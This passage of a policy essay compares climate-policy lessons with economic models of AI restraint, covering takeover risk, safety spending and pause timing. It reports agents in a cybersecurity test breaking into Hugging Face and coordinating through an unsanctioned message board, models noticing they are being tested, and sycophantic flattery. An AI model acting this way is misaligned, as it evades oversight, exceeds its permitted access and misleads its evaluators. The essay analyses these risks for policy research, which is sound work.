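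The legal form of a measure helps explain the difference. A new US president can withdraw a working group's estimate in a day and an EPA rule in a year or two. Weakening the EU's permit market takes a majority in the European Parliament and the agreement of most national governments. Even so, the EU has hesitated when households would bear the costs directly. In 2025 it agreed to postpone a second permit market, for heating and road fuel, from 2027 to 2028.

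Legal protection is not complete, however. Spain guaranteed payments to solar investors, then cut them during its debt crisis when the bill became too large. The endangerment finding had a long scientific record behind it and survived a court challenge, but it lasted a little over 16 years.

Emissions cuts driven by cheaper technology were harder for a new government to reverse. The Clean Power Plan would have required the US power industry to cut its emissions to 32% below their 2005 level by 2030. The Supreme Court suspended the plan in 2016, but the industry reached that level in 2019 anyway, mainly because gas, wind and solar power had replaced coal. EPA (2019), the analysis for the plan's repeal, projected that power plants would emit 1,743 million short tons of carbon dioxide in 2030 without the plan, and the same amount with it if states could trade permits nationally. If each state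 had to meet its goal alone, emissions would be only 3.5% lower. The projected cost of the last ton Texas had to cut fell from $13 in the 2015 analysis to zero.

EPA was defending the repeal and had a reason to find it harmless, but the industry's actual emissions support that conclusion. The episode supports early spending on technology over early limits, although climate policy did little to make gas cheap.

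Policy reversals can still slow the spread of cheap technology, although existing wind and solar farms will keep running. *Trump's Climate Rollbacks Will Keep US Emissions Higher for Longer* (Hirji, Roston and Pike, 2026) concludes that the changes since January 2025 have altered the path of US energy use. *What EPA's climate denial means for the energy transition* (Boudreau, 2026) calls the pace of new renewable power after 2030 highly uncertain.

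The European examples also leave cause and effect unclear. Swedish voters may have kept the carbon tax because it was well designed, or because they had wanted one before it was adopted. In the second case, the same design would not have lasted in the United States.

A durable measure is not always a good one. The 2007 law that failed to create an industry for fuel from plant waste also increased the amount of corn ethanol that refiners must blend into gasoline. That requirement has had strong support from farmers and has survived every change of government since. In 2022, Tyler Lark and colleagues estimated that the additional ethanol was no better for the climate than gasoline, and probably worse.

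## Economic models of when to restrain AI

Economists have recently built formal models of how fast to develop or adopt AI, how much risk to accept for its benefits, and how much to spend on making it safer. These models borrow many ideas from environmental economics, such as irreversible harm, learning, and a hazard that depends on an accumulated stock. In them, waiting usually means delaying AI, which is itself the costly restraint, so a government that slows AI down before it knows how large the danger is would be acting early. A wait-and-see policy would instead let AI proceed until harm appears.

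### Learning with time and learning through use

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a technology that has large benefits but may also cause large harms, which society learns about as time passes. They show that delaying adoption can be best if the harm is irreversible. Joshua Gans (2025) assumes instead that society learns about AI's harms by using it. Slow adoption would then slow learning, which is a reason to adopt faster as long as people can reverse the harm.

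A two-year example shows how much depends on these assumptions. Full use of an AI system brings a benefit of 10 a year, but the system has a 20% chance of being harmful. A year of full use of a harmful system does harm of 80 if the harm is permanent, or 20 if people can undo most of it. Using the system in only a tenth of the economy brings a tenth of the benefit and a tenth of the harm. By the end of the first year, any use, even a small trial, reveals whether the system is harmful, and society then decides whether to use it in the second. The table shows the expected net benefit over both years.

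| Choice in the first year | Permanent harm, truth emerges with time | Permanent harm, truth emerges only through use | Reversible harm, truth emerges with time | Reversible harm, truth emerges only through use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full use | 2 | 2 | 14 | 14 |
| Use in a tenth of the economy | 7.4 | 7.4 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| No use | 8 | 0 | 8 | 6 |

In the example, if the harm is permanent, society should hold off when it will learn how dangerous AI is without using it, and run a small trial when it will not. If people can undo most of the harm, full use is best in either case. The trial looks attractive partly because the example assumes that it reveals everything. A trial of today's AI may reveal little about a more capable successor, and some harms may appear only at large scale.

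### An adaptive speed limit

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning from greater use and learning from the passage of time in one model. The technology is either good or bad, and nobody knows which at the start. In each period a firm decides how far to scale it up, and the firm can never scale it back. The two kinds of learning can interact, for example when a side effect of heavy use takes years to appear.

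In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the firm knows at least as much as the regulator, but it bears less of the harm than society does or keeps more of the gain. The regulator could respond with taxes, fixed caps or more complicated rules, but Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend a simple limit. The regulator works out how far it would scale up the technology at each date if it were in charge and had only its own information. That level becomes the legal maximum, and the firm may stay below it without penalty. Good news can make the limit rise faster, and bad news can stop it from rising.

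Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule offers a better worst-case guarantee. Under this rule, society always does at least as well as it would if the regulator ran the technology itself, whatever the firm privately knows. Because the firm is more eager to take risks than society, it will stay below the limit only if it has good reason for caution. Society also benefits from that caution.

If the number of possible scales is finite, this is also the only rule offering that guarantee which a regulator would never have reason to replace partway through. This only partly solves the problem that undid US carbon policy, because the regulator in the model keeps the same goals throughout, while a real government may be succeeded by one that wants to remove the limit.

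The result supports a speed limit but does not determine how fast the limit should rise. To set that rate, the regulator needs a starting estimate of the danger and a way to interpret new evidence, and people disagree about both. The model also has only one firm, so no rival can overtake it while it obeys the limit. Because the firm can never scale back, the model leaves out the reversible harm that leads Gans to favor speed.

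### How much risk to accept

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much risk of extinction is worth accepting for faster growth. In his model, AI raises growth to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. The acceptable risk depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, and on whether AI also helps people live longer.

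Figures from his later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), show why. The paper values an average American's remaining life at about 180 times a year's consumption, based on the $10 million at which US agencies value a life. Spread over 40 years, that is 4.5 years of consumption for each year of life. If η is 2, as in Nordhaus's model, even infinite wealth could raise this value only to 5.5, so people should accept at most an 18% risk of death in return for infinite wealth tomorrow. If η is 1, the value of a year of life keeps rising with wealth, so there is no such limit.

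If AI doubled everyone's remaining years and changed nothing else, people who cared only about their life expectancy would accept a risk of up to 50%. This is why Jones found that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality. This reasoning is weak in that both the risk and the benefits are assumptions. The basic version also treats AI as a single gamble and leaves out the possibility that the same benefits might be available later at a lower risk.

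*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) considers an AI that outperforms people at every economically valuable task and takes over society's main decisions. ("P(doom)" is a common name for the probability that AI causes human extinction.) If the AI's goals match human interests, the economy grows about as fast as computing hardware, by perhaps 20% to 30% a year. If its goals do not match, people may die out immediately, or much later, after the AI gains some new ability.

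Growiec and Prettner ask what a planner who cares about human welfare would choose. With what they consider a realistic level of risk aversion, the planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk of extinction from AI. If some of the risk were unavoidable, the planner might prefer not to develop the AI at all. The gains from AI can outweigh the risk of extinction only if welfare can keep rising without limit as people get richer. Even then, the planner would pay heavily for safety.

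Growiec and Prettner disagree with Jones less than their conclusions suggest, because in both models the acceptable risk depends on whether there is a limit to how much wealth can improve life. No experiment can measure what life would be worth at a thousand times today's income. Growiec and Prettner also expect an AI takeover to be irreversible, even if the AI's goals turn out to be wrong. Someone who expects to notice and correct such mistakes would accept more risk.

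### How much to spend on safety

In his 2025 paper, Jones takes it for granted that companies will develop AI and asks how much to spend on reducing the danger. People divide their income between consumption and safety, and a one-time risk of extinction comes at the end of the period. The best share of income to spend on safety, s, satisfies

s/(1 − s) = E × δ × V

Here δ is the risk, V is the value of remaining life in years of consumption, and E is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones first uses values he regards as cautious. With E at 0.01, δ at 1% and V at 180, the right side is 1.8%, so people should spend almost 2% of their income on safety.

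The full version of the model covers ten years and has a starting risk of 1%, half of which no amount of money can remove. Spending an entire year's output would eliminate half of the rest. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, which would lower the risk to about 0.67% in the model. If the risk starts at 0.5%, the best share is 8.3%. Across many random combinations of assumptions, the best share averages more than 8%.

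These results don't count the welfare of future generations. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the $85,000 that the United States produces per person in a year. The people who would pay for safety are the ones in danger, and the danger is only a decade away, so the dispute between Nordhaus and Stern over how to value people born a century from now hardly matters. Including future generations would only raise the best level of spending.

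For comparison, Jones points to the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of its output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He admits that the analogy has many limits and that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount.

The result's weakest assumption is how much safety spending reduces risk. The model assumes that spending a full year's output would remove half of the removable risk. If it removed less than about 15%, the same equations would put the best level of spending at zero. Nobody has measured this effect. The model also fixes the date when the danger arrives, so the result supports paying for safety research but does not show whether delaying AI would help.

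### Risk that comes with time and risk that comes with progress

Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2026), separate two sources of danger. Some risk builds up with time, because people live alongside a dangerous technology. Other risk comes with progress itself, because each advance could go wrong however long people take to make it. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, writes the total for a path of AI development, before any safety research, as

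H = ∫ h(F) × t′(F) dF + ∫ k(F) dF

F is the capability of the most advanced AI, and t′(F) is the time developers spend at each level of capability. h is the hazard per month at a given level, and k is the hazard per unit of progress. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the total hazard.

Slowing down makes the first term larger and leaves the second unchanged. Suppose AI passes through ten levels, with a hazard of 0.01 for each month spent at a level and 0.03 for each step up. At one month per level, H is 0.4 and the chance of catastrophe is 33%. At two months per level, H is 0.5 and the chance is 39%. Slowing down therefore reduces the risk only if people use the extra time to make AI safer, or if the hazard of each step rises with speed. If halving the speed also halved the hazard of each step, H would fall to 0.35 and the chance to 30%.

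Trammell and Aschenbrenner also suggest that humanity may be in a "time of perils," able to build dangerous technologies but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth could shorten this period and improve the odds of long-run survival, even if it raised the risk in the near term. This depends on richer societies spending more on safety, which is not guaranteed.

A simple rule for timing follows from the same distinction. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the one-time risk of introducing a superhuman AI against the other dangers people face while they wait. It is better to wait as long as another year of safety research adds more to people's chance of survival than that year's other dangers take away. Binder was surprised by how easily accepting a risk of a few percent could become rational. He also worried that selfish developers who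 valued their own survival would accept larger risks. Sharing safety techniques with them might then lead them to launch sooner without making the world safer.

### What delay costs people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) counts deaths from ordinary causes as the harm of waiting. About 170,000 people die every day, and an AI far more capable than humans might cure most diseases and reverse aging. Bostrom compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. His analysis considers only people alive today.

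Without such an AI, an average person has about 40 years left. If the AI gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, remaining life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. On those numbers, an immediate launch raises average life expectancy unless the chance that the AI kills everyone is above 97%. If the AI would add only 20 years to the average life, the threshold falls to 33%.

These thresholds compare launching now with never launching. When people can also wait for safety research, the date that gives the longest life expectancy comes when the risk has fallen to

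(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + g)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate today (1 in 40), m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch (1 in 1,400), and g is the yearly rate at which research reduces the risk. The table shows this threshold and the waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch when the risk is below | Wait if the risk starts at 5% | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
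|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best wait is often short when safety research is very fast, because AI soon becomes safe enough. It is also often short when research is very slow, because waiting then improves safety too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime.

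These results depend mainly on the gain in life expectancy. If the risk started at 20% and research cut it by 10% a year, the best wait would be eight months if a successful AI gave people 1,400 years, but nearly 11 years if it gave them 60.

In Bostrom's model, discounting can lengthen the best wait before launching AI, because most of the extra years of life from a successful launch lie far in the future. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, a discount rate of 3% raises the best wait from zero to 29 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as today, the best choice is again to launch at once. In climate models, by contrast, heavy discounting weakens the case for restraint.

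Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety research proceeds at a constant rate. Before the most capable AI exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once it exists, they can test the real system and use it to help with their work. Bostrom expects a burst of progress lasting weeks or months, then about a year of fairly fast progress, and then a slowdown. In many versions of the model, the best approach, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth," is to develop the AI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before releasing it widely.

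In another version, nobody knows the starting risk, and researchers test the system each time they have reduced the risk by another fifth. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and hold it back if it keeps failing, because a date fixed in advance cannot take the results into account. This plan has option value only if those in charge are willing to change their decision based on the results.

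Bostrom also gives practical reasons to doubt long pauses:

- A pause that comes too early may seem pointless and make people less willing to pause later, when it would help more.
- Development may move to less careful companies or countries, or into secret military programs.
- Computing power and better methods may pile up during the pause and cause a dangerous leap when it ends.
- Governments may build an oppressive system of control to enforce the pause, or extend a temporary one until it becomes permanent.

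These are possible outcomes without probabilities attached, so they show what a pause would have to avoid more than whether it would fail.

The 2026 paper's results also depend heavily on counting only people now alive. Bostrom's earlier work, from 2003, showed that even very long delays can be best for someone who counts all future generations, if they reduce the risk of extinction. The 2026 paper warns that its results do not by themselves imply any policy.

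Critics doubt that readers will respect that limit. One reader, commenting on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* at LessWrong, an online forum, objected that the calculation assumes away almost all moral and practical problems, and predicted that people would quote it in support of acceleration anyway. Someone replied that the narrow viewpoint was worth studying as one part of a fuller ethical view, without endorsing it as correct. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

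### Safety knowledge as a protective stock

Bostrom assumes that safety research reduces the risk at a known rate. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks what a regulator can promise when nobody knows how productive that research is.

The regulator in Gan's model promises that the total hazard from AI will never exceed 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. It also promises that no level of AI capability will arrive more than 12 months late, so that a rival country cannot take the lead.

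An AI company divides its computing power among serving customers, developing more capable AI, and safety research. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, that makes every later model less dangerous:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard. The stock grows each month by

dS/dt = 0.086 × a × (0.5 + 0.5 × √(s/0.05))

where s is the share of computing power that goes to safety and a is the productivity of safety research, with 1 as Gan's central value. At that value and the usual 5% share, a month of research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Devoting all computing power to safety means using 20 times as much of it, but the stock then grows only 2.7 times as fast.

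The scenario's main numbers come from *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario, going from an AI that fully automates coding to one that outperforms top human experts at almost every intellectual task takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes control from people. The 75% is a judgment that Gan uses as an input to the model, not a result of it. The group gave the figure "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about how hard the problem is. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of such risks range from 5% to 10%.

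Gan's central value for research productivity also comes from the AI Futures Project, which guessed that a good system of regulation could reduce the 75% to about 40%. Gan treats that system as a 12-month pause at the start and calculates how productive research would have to be to achieve the reduction.

### Whether a regulator can keep both promises

Gan first calculates the least productivity that could possibly be enough.

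1. Without any safety knowledge, merely operating the final AI would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. S therefore has to reach ln 57, or about 4.05.
2. With all computing power on safety and a at 1, S grows by about 0.236 a month, so reaching 4.05 takes 17.2 months.
3. The company has 30 months, made up of the 18 it needs at full speed and the 12 months of permitted delay.
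4. Dividing 17.2 by 30 gives 0.57. If research is less than 57% as productive as the central value, no policy can keep both promises.

Even 57% may not be enough, because this calculation leaves no computing power for developing the AI. Gan therefore looks for a workable policy, in which the company stops advancing its AI for the first year and puts all its computing power into safety. Its computing power doubles every six months, so it quadruples during that year. The company can then follow its original development path one year late, using 12.5% of its computing power instead of 50%. If the rest goes to safety, the company keeps both promises as long as productivity is at least 0.69.

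| Policy | Lowest productivity at which it keeps both promises | Chance of catastrophe at central productivity | Loss of customer services over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | breaks the ceiling | 75% | none |
| A year of safety research, then all spare computing power to safety | 0.69 | 2% | 13% |
| 7.5 months of safety research, then 40% of computing power to safety | 1.00 | 8% | 4.1% |
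| A year of safety research, then 5% of computing power to safety | 1.08 | 9% | 4.7% |

Gan's headline comparison is between an 8% chance of catastrophe under the strictest policy and a 75% chance at full speed. However, the 75% assumes the central value for the productivity of safety research, while the 8% assumes 0.69 times that value. With the central value in both cases, the chance under the strictest policy is 2%.

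The 13% loss of services over five years understates how hard the policy would be to adopt. Customers get nothing for the first 30 months, and the loss is that small only because services are much more valuable afterward. If development at full speed takes 36 months instead of 18, the five-year loss rises to 43%.

Catastrophe can still be likely when the hazard stays below the ceiling. A constant hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months would give a 77% chance of catastrophe, slightly higher than at full speed. The policies in the table have a much lower chance because they keep the hazard far below the ceiling for most of that time.

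A regulator could instead fix how companies divide their computing power, which would make the dates predictable but leave the risk uncertain. With a ceiling on the monthly hazard, the length of the delay is uncertain. If productivity were half its central value, Gan's version of the ceiling would delay AI far longer than the year allowed, by about 25 to 33 months depending on how the hazard is adjusted.

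If safety research achieves nothing, rules that slow development by limiting its share of computing power raise the modeled chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points, because the company spends longer at each dangerous level. Under the same assumption, a 12-month pause at the start lowers that chance by almost 5 points, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and the company later passes through the most dangerous levels faster. That benefit could disappear if rapid progress is more dangerous than the model assumes.

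Gan's weakest assumption may be that what researchers learn from today's AI will protect people from much stronger systems. If half of that knowledge became useless by then, the strictest policy would need a productivity of 1.07 instead of 0.69. Gan also assumes that companies obey the rules and that assessors can measure the hazard. The productivity thresholds stay the same if the 75% is replaced with 25% or 5%, but only because Gan tightens the ceiling in proportion.

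### An early pause or a late one

Gan and Bostrom disagree about when a pause does the most good. In Gan's model, each month of a pause reduces the total hazard by

m × A − w

where m is the safety knowledge gained in the month, A is the hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard of keeping the current AI running. With safety research at its usual share, a month at the very start gains 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. The gain shrinks as AI becomes more dangerous and less of the hazard lies ahead, and after about month 16 a pause does more harm than good.

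A 12-month pause at the start, with the company's development effort moved to safety, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. Pausing at the start remains best even if research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period. If half of the early knowledge also becomes useless, the best time to start is month 9, but waiting until then lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 30% to 27%.

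Bostrom's case for a late pause depends on a much larger burst of progress once researchers can study the finished system, and on that system being safe to keep. In Bostrom's main model, catastrophe can come only from launching the AI, so the only harm from holding it back is the ordinary deaths that occur in the meantime. In Gan's scenario, an AI at the end of a full-speed run has a hazard of about 0.6 a month even if nobody develops it further, which means a 45% chance of catastrophe in a single month unless research lowers the hazard. A company that planned to pause at that point would have to be confident that it could contain the system while studying it.

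## Where the climate comparison holds for AI and where it fails

Economists' models of AI restraint depend on numbers that nobody has measured, so other writers have looked to climate policy. A 2026 essay in Resources, a magazine about environmental economics, applies Weitzman's argument about catastrophic tails to AI. Its author does not know how likely an AI catastrophe is, but thinks even a small chance justifies rules to reduce it. The essay describes AI as "like climate change on steroids" because both dangers are global and perhaps irreversible, but the worst AI outcomes could come within years instead of decades or centuries. The author concludes that governments must start at once, and warns that the US federal government has still not adopted many good climate policies, including carbon prices.

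Weitzman's argument alone is not enough to decide when to act. A close deadline leaves less time to learn and less time to fix a rule that turns out badly.

In *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture published by the Australian Treasury, the economist and government minister Andrew Leigh explains why governments spend too little on preventing extinction. Most of his reasons also apply to climate change. The costs come now, many of the people who would benefit are not yet born, and each country gains from what the others spend. Voters also reward governments more for a visible rescue than for preventing a disaster.

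Leigh adds that markets for new technology favor dangerous capability over defense. The chance of extinction rises with dangerous capability and falls with defensive capacity. Companies profit from capability, but much of the gain from defense goes to their rivals and to later generations.

Tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation by demanding more proof, and *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) finds similar language in the AI debate. In 2024, for example, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on advanced AI and insisted that rules rest on empirical evidence. The resemblance does not show that the AI skeptics are wrong. By 1965 researchers had strong evidence that smoking kills, but nobody has comparable evidence about an AI takeover.

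Casper and colleagues more usefully distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it, for example by making them register large models, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. They accept that poor understanding can justify postponing substantive rules, but it is also a reason to adopt process rules early, because these produce the missing evidence. Of the 15 process measures they listed in February 2025, the United States, Britain and Canada had each fully adopted only one, a government AI institute. California adopted several that September, a year after Newsom's veto.

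Other writers doubt that such comparisons help much. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) accepts that policymakers often reason well by analogy, but argues that the frameworks they borrow are hard to apply to AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats climate treaties as both a warning and a model, so governments still have to work out which parts to copy. Checking AI against the five conditions under which waiting is worthwhile gives a more specific test.

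### Whether waiting brings knowledge

Expert estimates of the danger have not converged. Leigh cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, in which the median chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Between 41% and 51% of the researchers gave a figure above 10%. In a smaller survey in 2016, before modern chatbots existed, the median chance of an extremely bad outcome was also 5%. Like the Charney range for climate sensitivity, the median estimate stayed about the same while the field changed.

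In a study published in 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people worried about AI and skeptics for eight weeks to test whether discussion would narrow the gap between them. Neither group moved much. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the skeptics' was 0.12%. The institute also looked for events before 2030 that might settle the dispute, and the most informative one would on average close only about 5% of the gap. The groups were small and hand-picked, but the result suggests that a government could wait until 2030 and still face much the same disagreement.

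The economist Robin Hanson makes the strongest case for learning before acting in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, published on Overcoming Bias. People have usually learned to control a technology by seeing how it works in practice, so Hanson sees little value in designing controls before the systems exist. He expects AI to improve gradually, with competing suppliers, and thinks liability insurance could cover much of the harm from systems that escape their owners' control.

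An incident in July 2026 partly supports this view. OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, the independent evaluator METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Researchers could not have studied such behavior in the weaker systems of a few years earlier. But they learned about it from a real break-in, and more capable agents might have done more damage before anyone understood what was happening.

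Stronger models are also harder to measure. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, in 2020. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Companies then stopped reporting MMLU scores, because errors in the questions make it almost impossible to score much above 93%. AI researchers have to keep replacing their tests, whereas climate scientists could still measure temperature with a thermometer from 1900.

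A model may also respond differently when it detects a test, which makes safe behavior in that test weaker evidence of safe behavior elsewhere. In one automated audit that Anthropic ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model's responses mentioned that the situation might be a test in about 13% of conversations. In the survey that Leigh cites, only 20% of researchers thought it at least 50% likely that users in 2028 would know the true reasons for a leading system's decisions.

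A long run without accidents does not prove much either. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. Even if every launch had carried a 10% risk of disaster, the chance of nine successes in a row would have been 39%.

### Whether late restraint would work

Owners can shut down an AI system far faster than a coal plant. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it flattered users too much. Grubb's argument about equipment that is slow to replace therefore barely applies to a model that runs only in its developer's data centers.

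Laws and treaties take much longer. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024, with most of its obligations taking effect later. Perlo (2025) notes in *After Paris* that governments needed 21 climate conferences to reach the Paris Agreement, whose main emissions pledges are not binding. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign even a general declaration. Perlo wants governments to draft an agreement now so that they can adopt it quickly if severe risks become concrete.

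Most specialists on the panel in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a study of European AI policy, expected AI to develop faster than governments could regulate it over the next decade. They considered strong global agreements highly desirable but much less likely. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its combined index of AI benchmarks rose almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before. If a law takes three years to pass, AI therefore changes more in that time than it would have earlier.

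In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue that the case for intervening can weaken even as the evidence improves. Closing borders works best at the start of a pandemic, when people know least about the disease. If harm spreads from one system to the next, delay multiplies the damage, while the burden of early precautions grows only in proportion to how long they last. If a failure doubled in extent every week, waiting four weeks would make it 16 times as large, while four weeks of unnecessary precautions would be only four times as burdensome as one.

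Another year of carbon emissions adds about as much warming as the year before, while some AI failures can spread from one system to another. Delay could therefore be more dangerous with AI than with climate change, but only for failures that spread. Kolt and colleagues say that whether failures spread depends on how closely AI systems connect with each other and with services such as power and water. Many AI failures stay within one company or one conversation.

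The earlier worked example can include this difference. Suppose that some dangers give a usable warning, after which late action costs 15 and prevents 90% of a loss of 100. Others arrive too suddenly for anyone to respond. With a 20% chance that the danger is real, waiting has a lower expected cost than spending 10 now only if more than two-thirds of real dangers give such a warning. Leigh thinks late action can still ensure survival in many environmental disasters, but much less often when an extinction threat arrives abruptly.

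A warning also has to produce a response. In climatexai's *Notes from the other existential risk*, a climate campaigner warns AI safety advocates not to count on a crisis to prompt action. Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and Pakistan's floods in 2022 did not lead to climate policies anywhere near the scale of the problem. The campaigner saw the same pattern after the Hugging Face attack, when people were shocked, then argued that OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards for the test, and then moved on to other news. California did sue OpenAI in November 2026, as the *Los Angeles Times* reported, but this was four months after the attack, and the lawsuit does not restrain other companies.

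### Whether restraint gets cheaper

Hanson repeats one of the main arguments for cutting emissions later, that money invested today will pay for more work in the future. The argument weakens as the danger gets closer. At a 5% return, $100 grows to $163 in ten years but to only $110 in two, and researchers may need those two years more than the extra $10.

Better AI could make restraint easier in another way. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has long argued that safety research and more capable models go together. Some safety methods, such as having one AI criticize another's answers, work only when the models are good enough. Researchers also need capable models to study the dangers that only such models create.

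There is some evidence that more capable models can help find dangers in other models. In July 2025 Anthropic reported on AI agents that searched another model for a flaw researchers had deliberately trained into it. A single agent found the flaw about 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Weaker models could not have done this work. But the researchers already knew the right answer, which they would not know when checking a new model for dangers nobody had planted.

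AI also speeds up work on making AI more capable. Suppose developers need 30 months to build a dangerous system and safety researchers need 40 months to learn how to control it. If AI makes both groups twice as fast, they need 15 and 20 months, so the controls still come too late. Amodei's argument supports moving ahead only if AI helps safety research more than it helps development, or if companies shift people and computing power toward safety. In The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*, OpenAI supports slowing development when safety requires it, but also lists building an automated AI researcher among its three main goals.

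Solar power eventually became cheap enough that people bought it even if they didn't care about the climate. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* doubts that safe AI will ever have a similar advantage over unsafe AI. One partial counterexample is training models to follow human preferences, a method that grew partly out of safety research. When OpenAI did this in 2022, people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of a model more than 100 times its size. Companies adopted the method because customers liked the results. Companies have less reason to pay for protection against a rare disaster that would mostly harm other people.

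Low costs may not be enough to secure restraint on AI. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that people already have the technology to stop climate change, and blames the failure to do so on vested interests, misinformation and economic structures. This understates how much falling clean energy prices have helped, but many governments still protect fossil fuels where clean energy is cheaper.

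### What accumulates in AI

Like carbon emissions, parts of AI development leave something behind, but they differ in how long it lasts.

| What builds up | What happens when people stop adding to it | Closest climate parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Released model weights | copies remain, and nobody can recall them all | carbon dioxide |
| Published methods | people continue to know them | carbon dioxide |
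| Advanced chips | they wear out or become obsolete within years | methane |
| Dependence on AI | it fades slowly and at a cost | roads and power stations |
| Harm from using a hosted model | it mostly stops when the owner shuts the model down | aircraft noise |

Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model. Once a company publishes them, anyone with suitable computers can keep a copy and remove the model's safeguards with further training. A government can forbid later releases, but it has no practical way to recall the earlier ones.

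Chips create a less permanent problem. If 15% of them went out of use each year and nobody made more, only about 20% would be left after ten years. A limit on chip production would therefore gradually reduce the stock of chips, while a limit on publishing weights would only stop the stock of published weights from growing.

An AI system is harder to withdraw once people depend on it, even when its owner has full control. In August 2025 OpenAI removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Users protested, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. A hospital or bank that had reorganized its work around AI would find it much harder to give up.

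None of these stocks has a fixed relationship with harm like the one between total carbon emissions and warming. The millionth copy of a model, for example, adds far less danger than the first public one. AI therefore has no equivalent of a carbon budget. The irreversible step may be a single release, so caution before that release can matter more than steady reductions over many years.

Old weights may also become less dangerous even though the files remain. A model that can find flaws in today's software will be less useful to criminals once programmers have used better tools to repair those flaws. But the danger fades only if defenses improve everywhere that matters, and some harms, such as a pandemic started with a model's help, would remain after the model was obsolete.

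Climatexai quotes researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, who argue that prevention becomes less feasible as more developers can build advanced systems. They want societies both to prepare for such systems and to try to control them. Climate campaigners neglected this kind of preparation for years. In 1992 Al Gore called the belief that people could adapt to almost anything "a kind of laziness," but he had abandoned that criticism by 2008.

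### Whether promises last

AI rules have changed as quickly as US climate policy. President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Casper and colleagues report that Canada's proposed AI law failed in Parliament. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's main rules for high-risk systems, some by 16 months. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026) refers to the act as amended in 2026.

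Company promises have been fragile too. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control superhuman AI. OpenAI dissolved the team within a year, and *Fortune* reported that the team had never received that share. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the central promise of its safety policy, which was not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. *Time* reported that the company saw little point in stopping while its competitors continued.

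A shorter promise can still be useful. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking, only to selected organizations so that they could secure their software. In June it released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The restriction gave defenders about two months. It did not depend on competitors making the same promise, but it would have achieved less if one had released an equally capable model in May.

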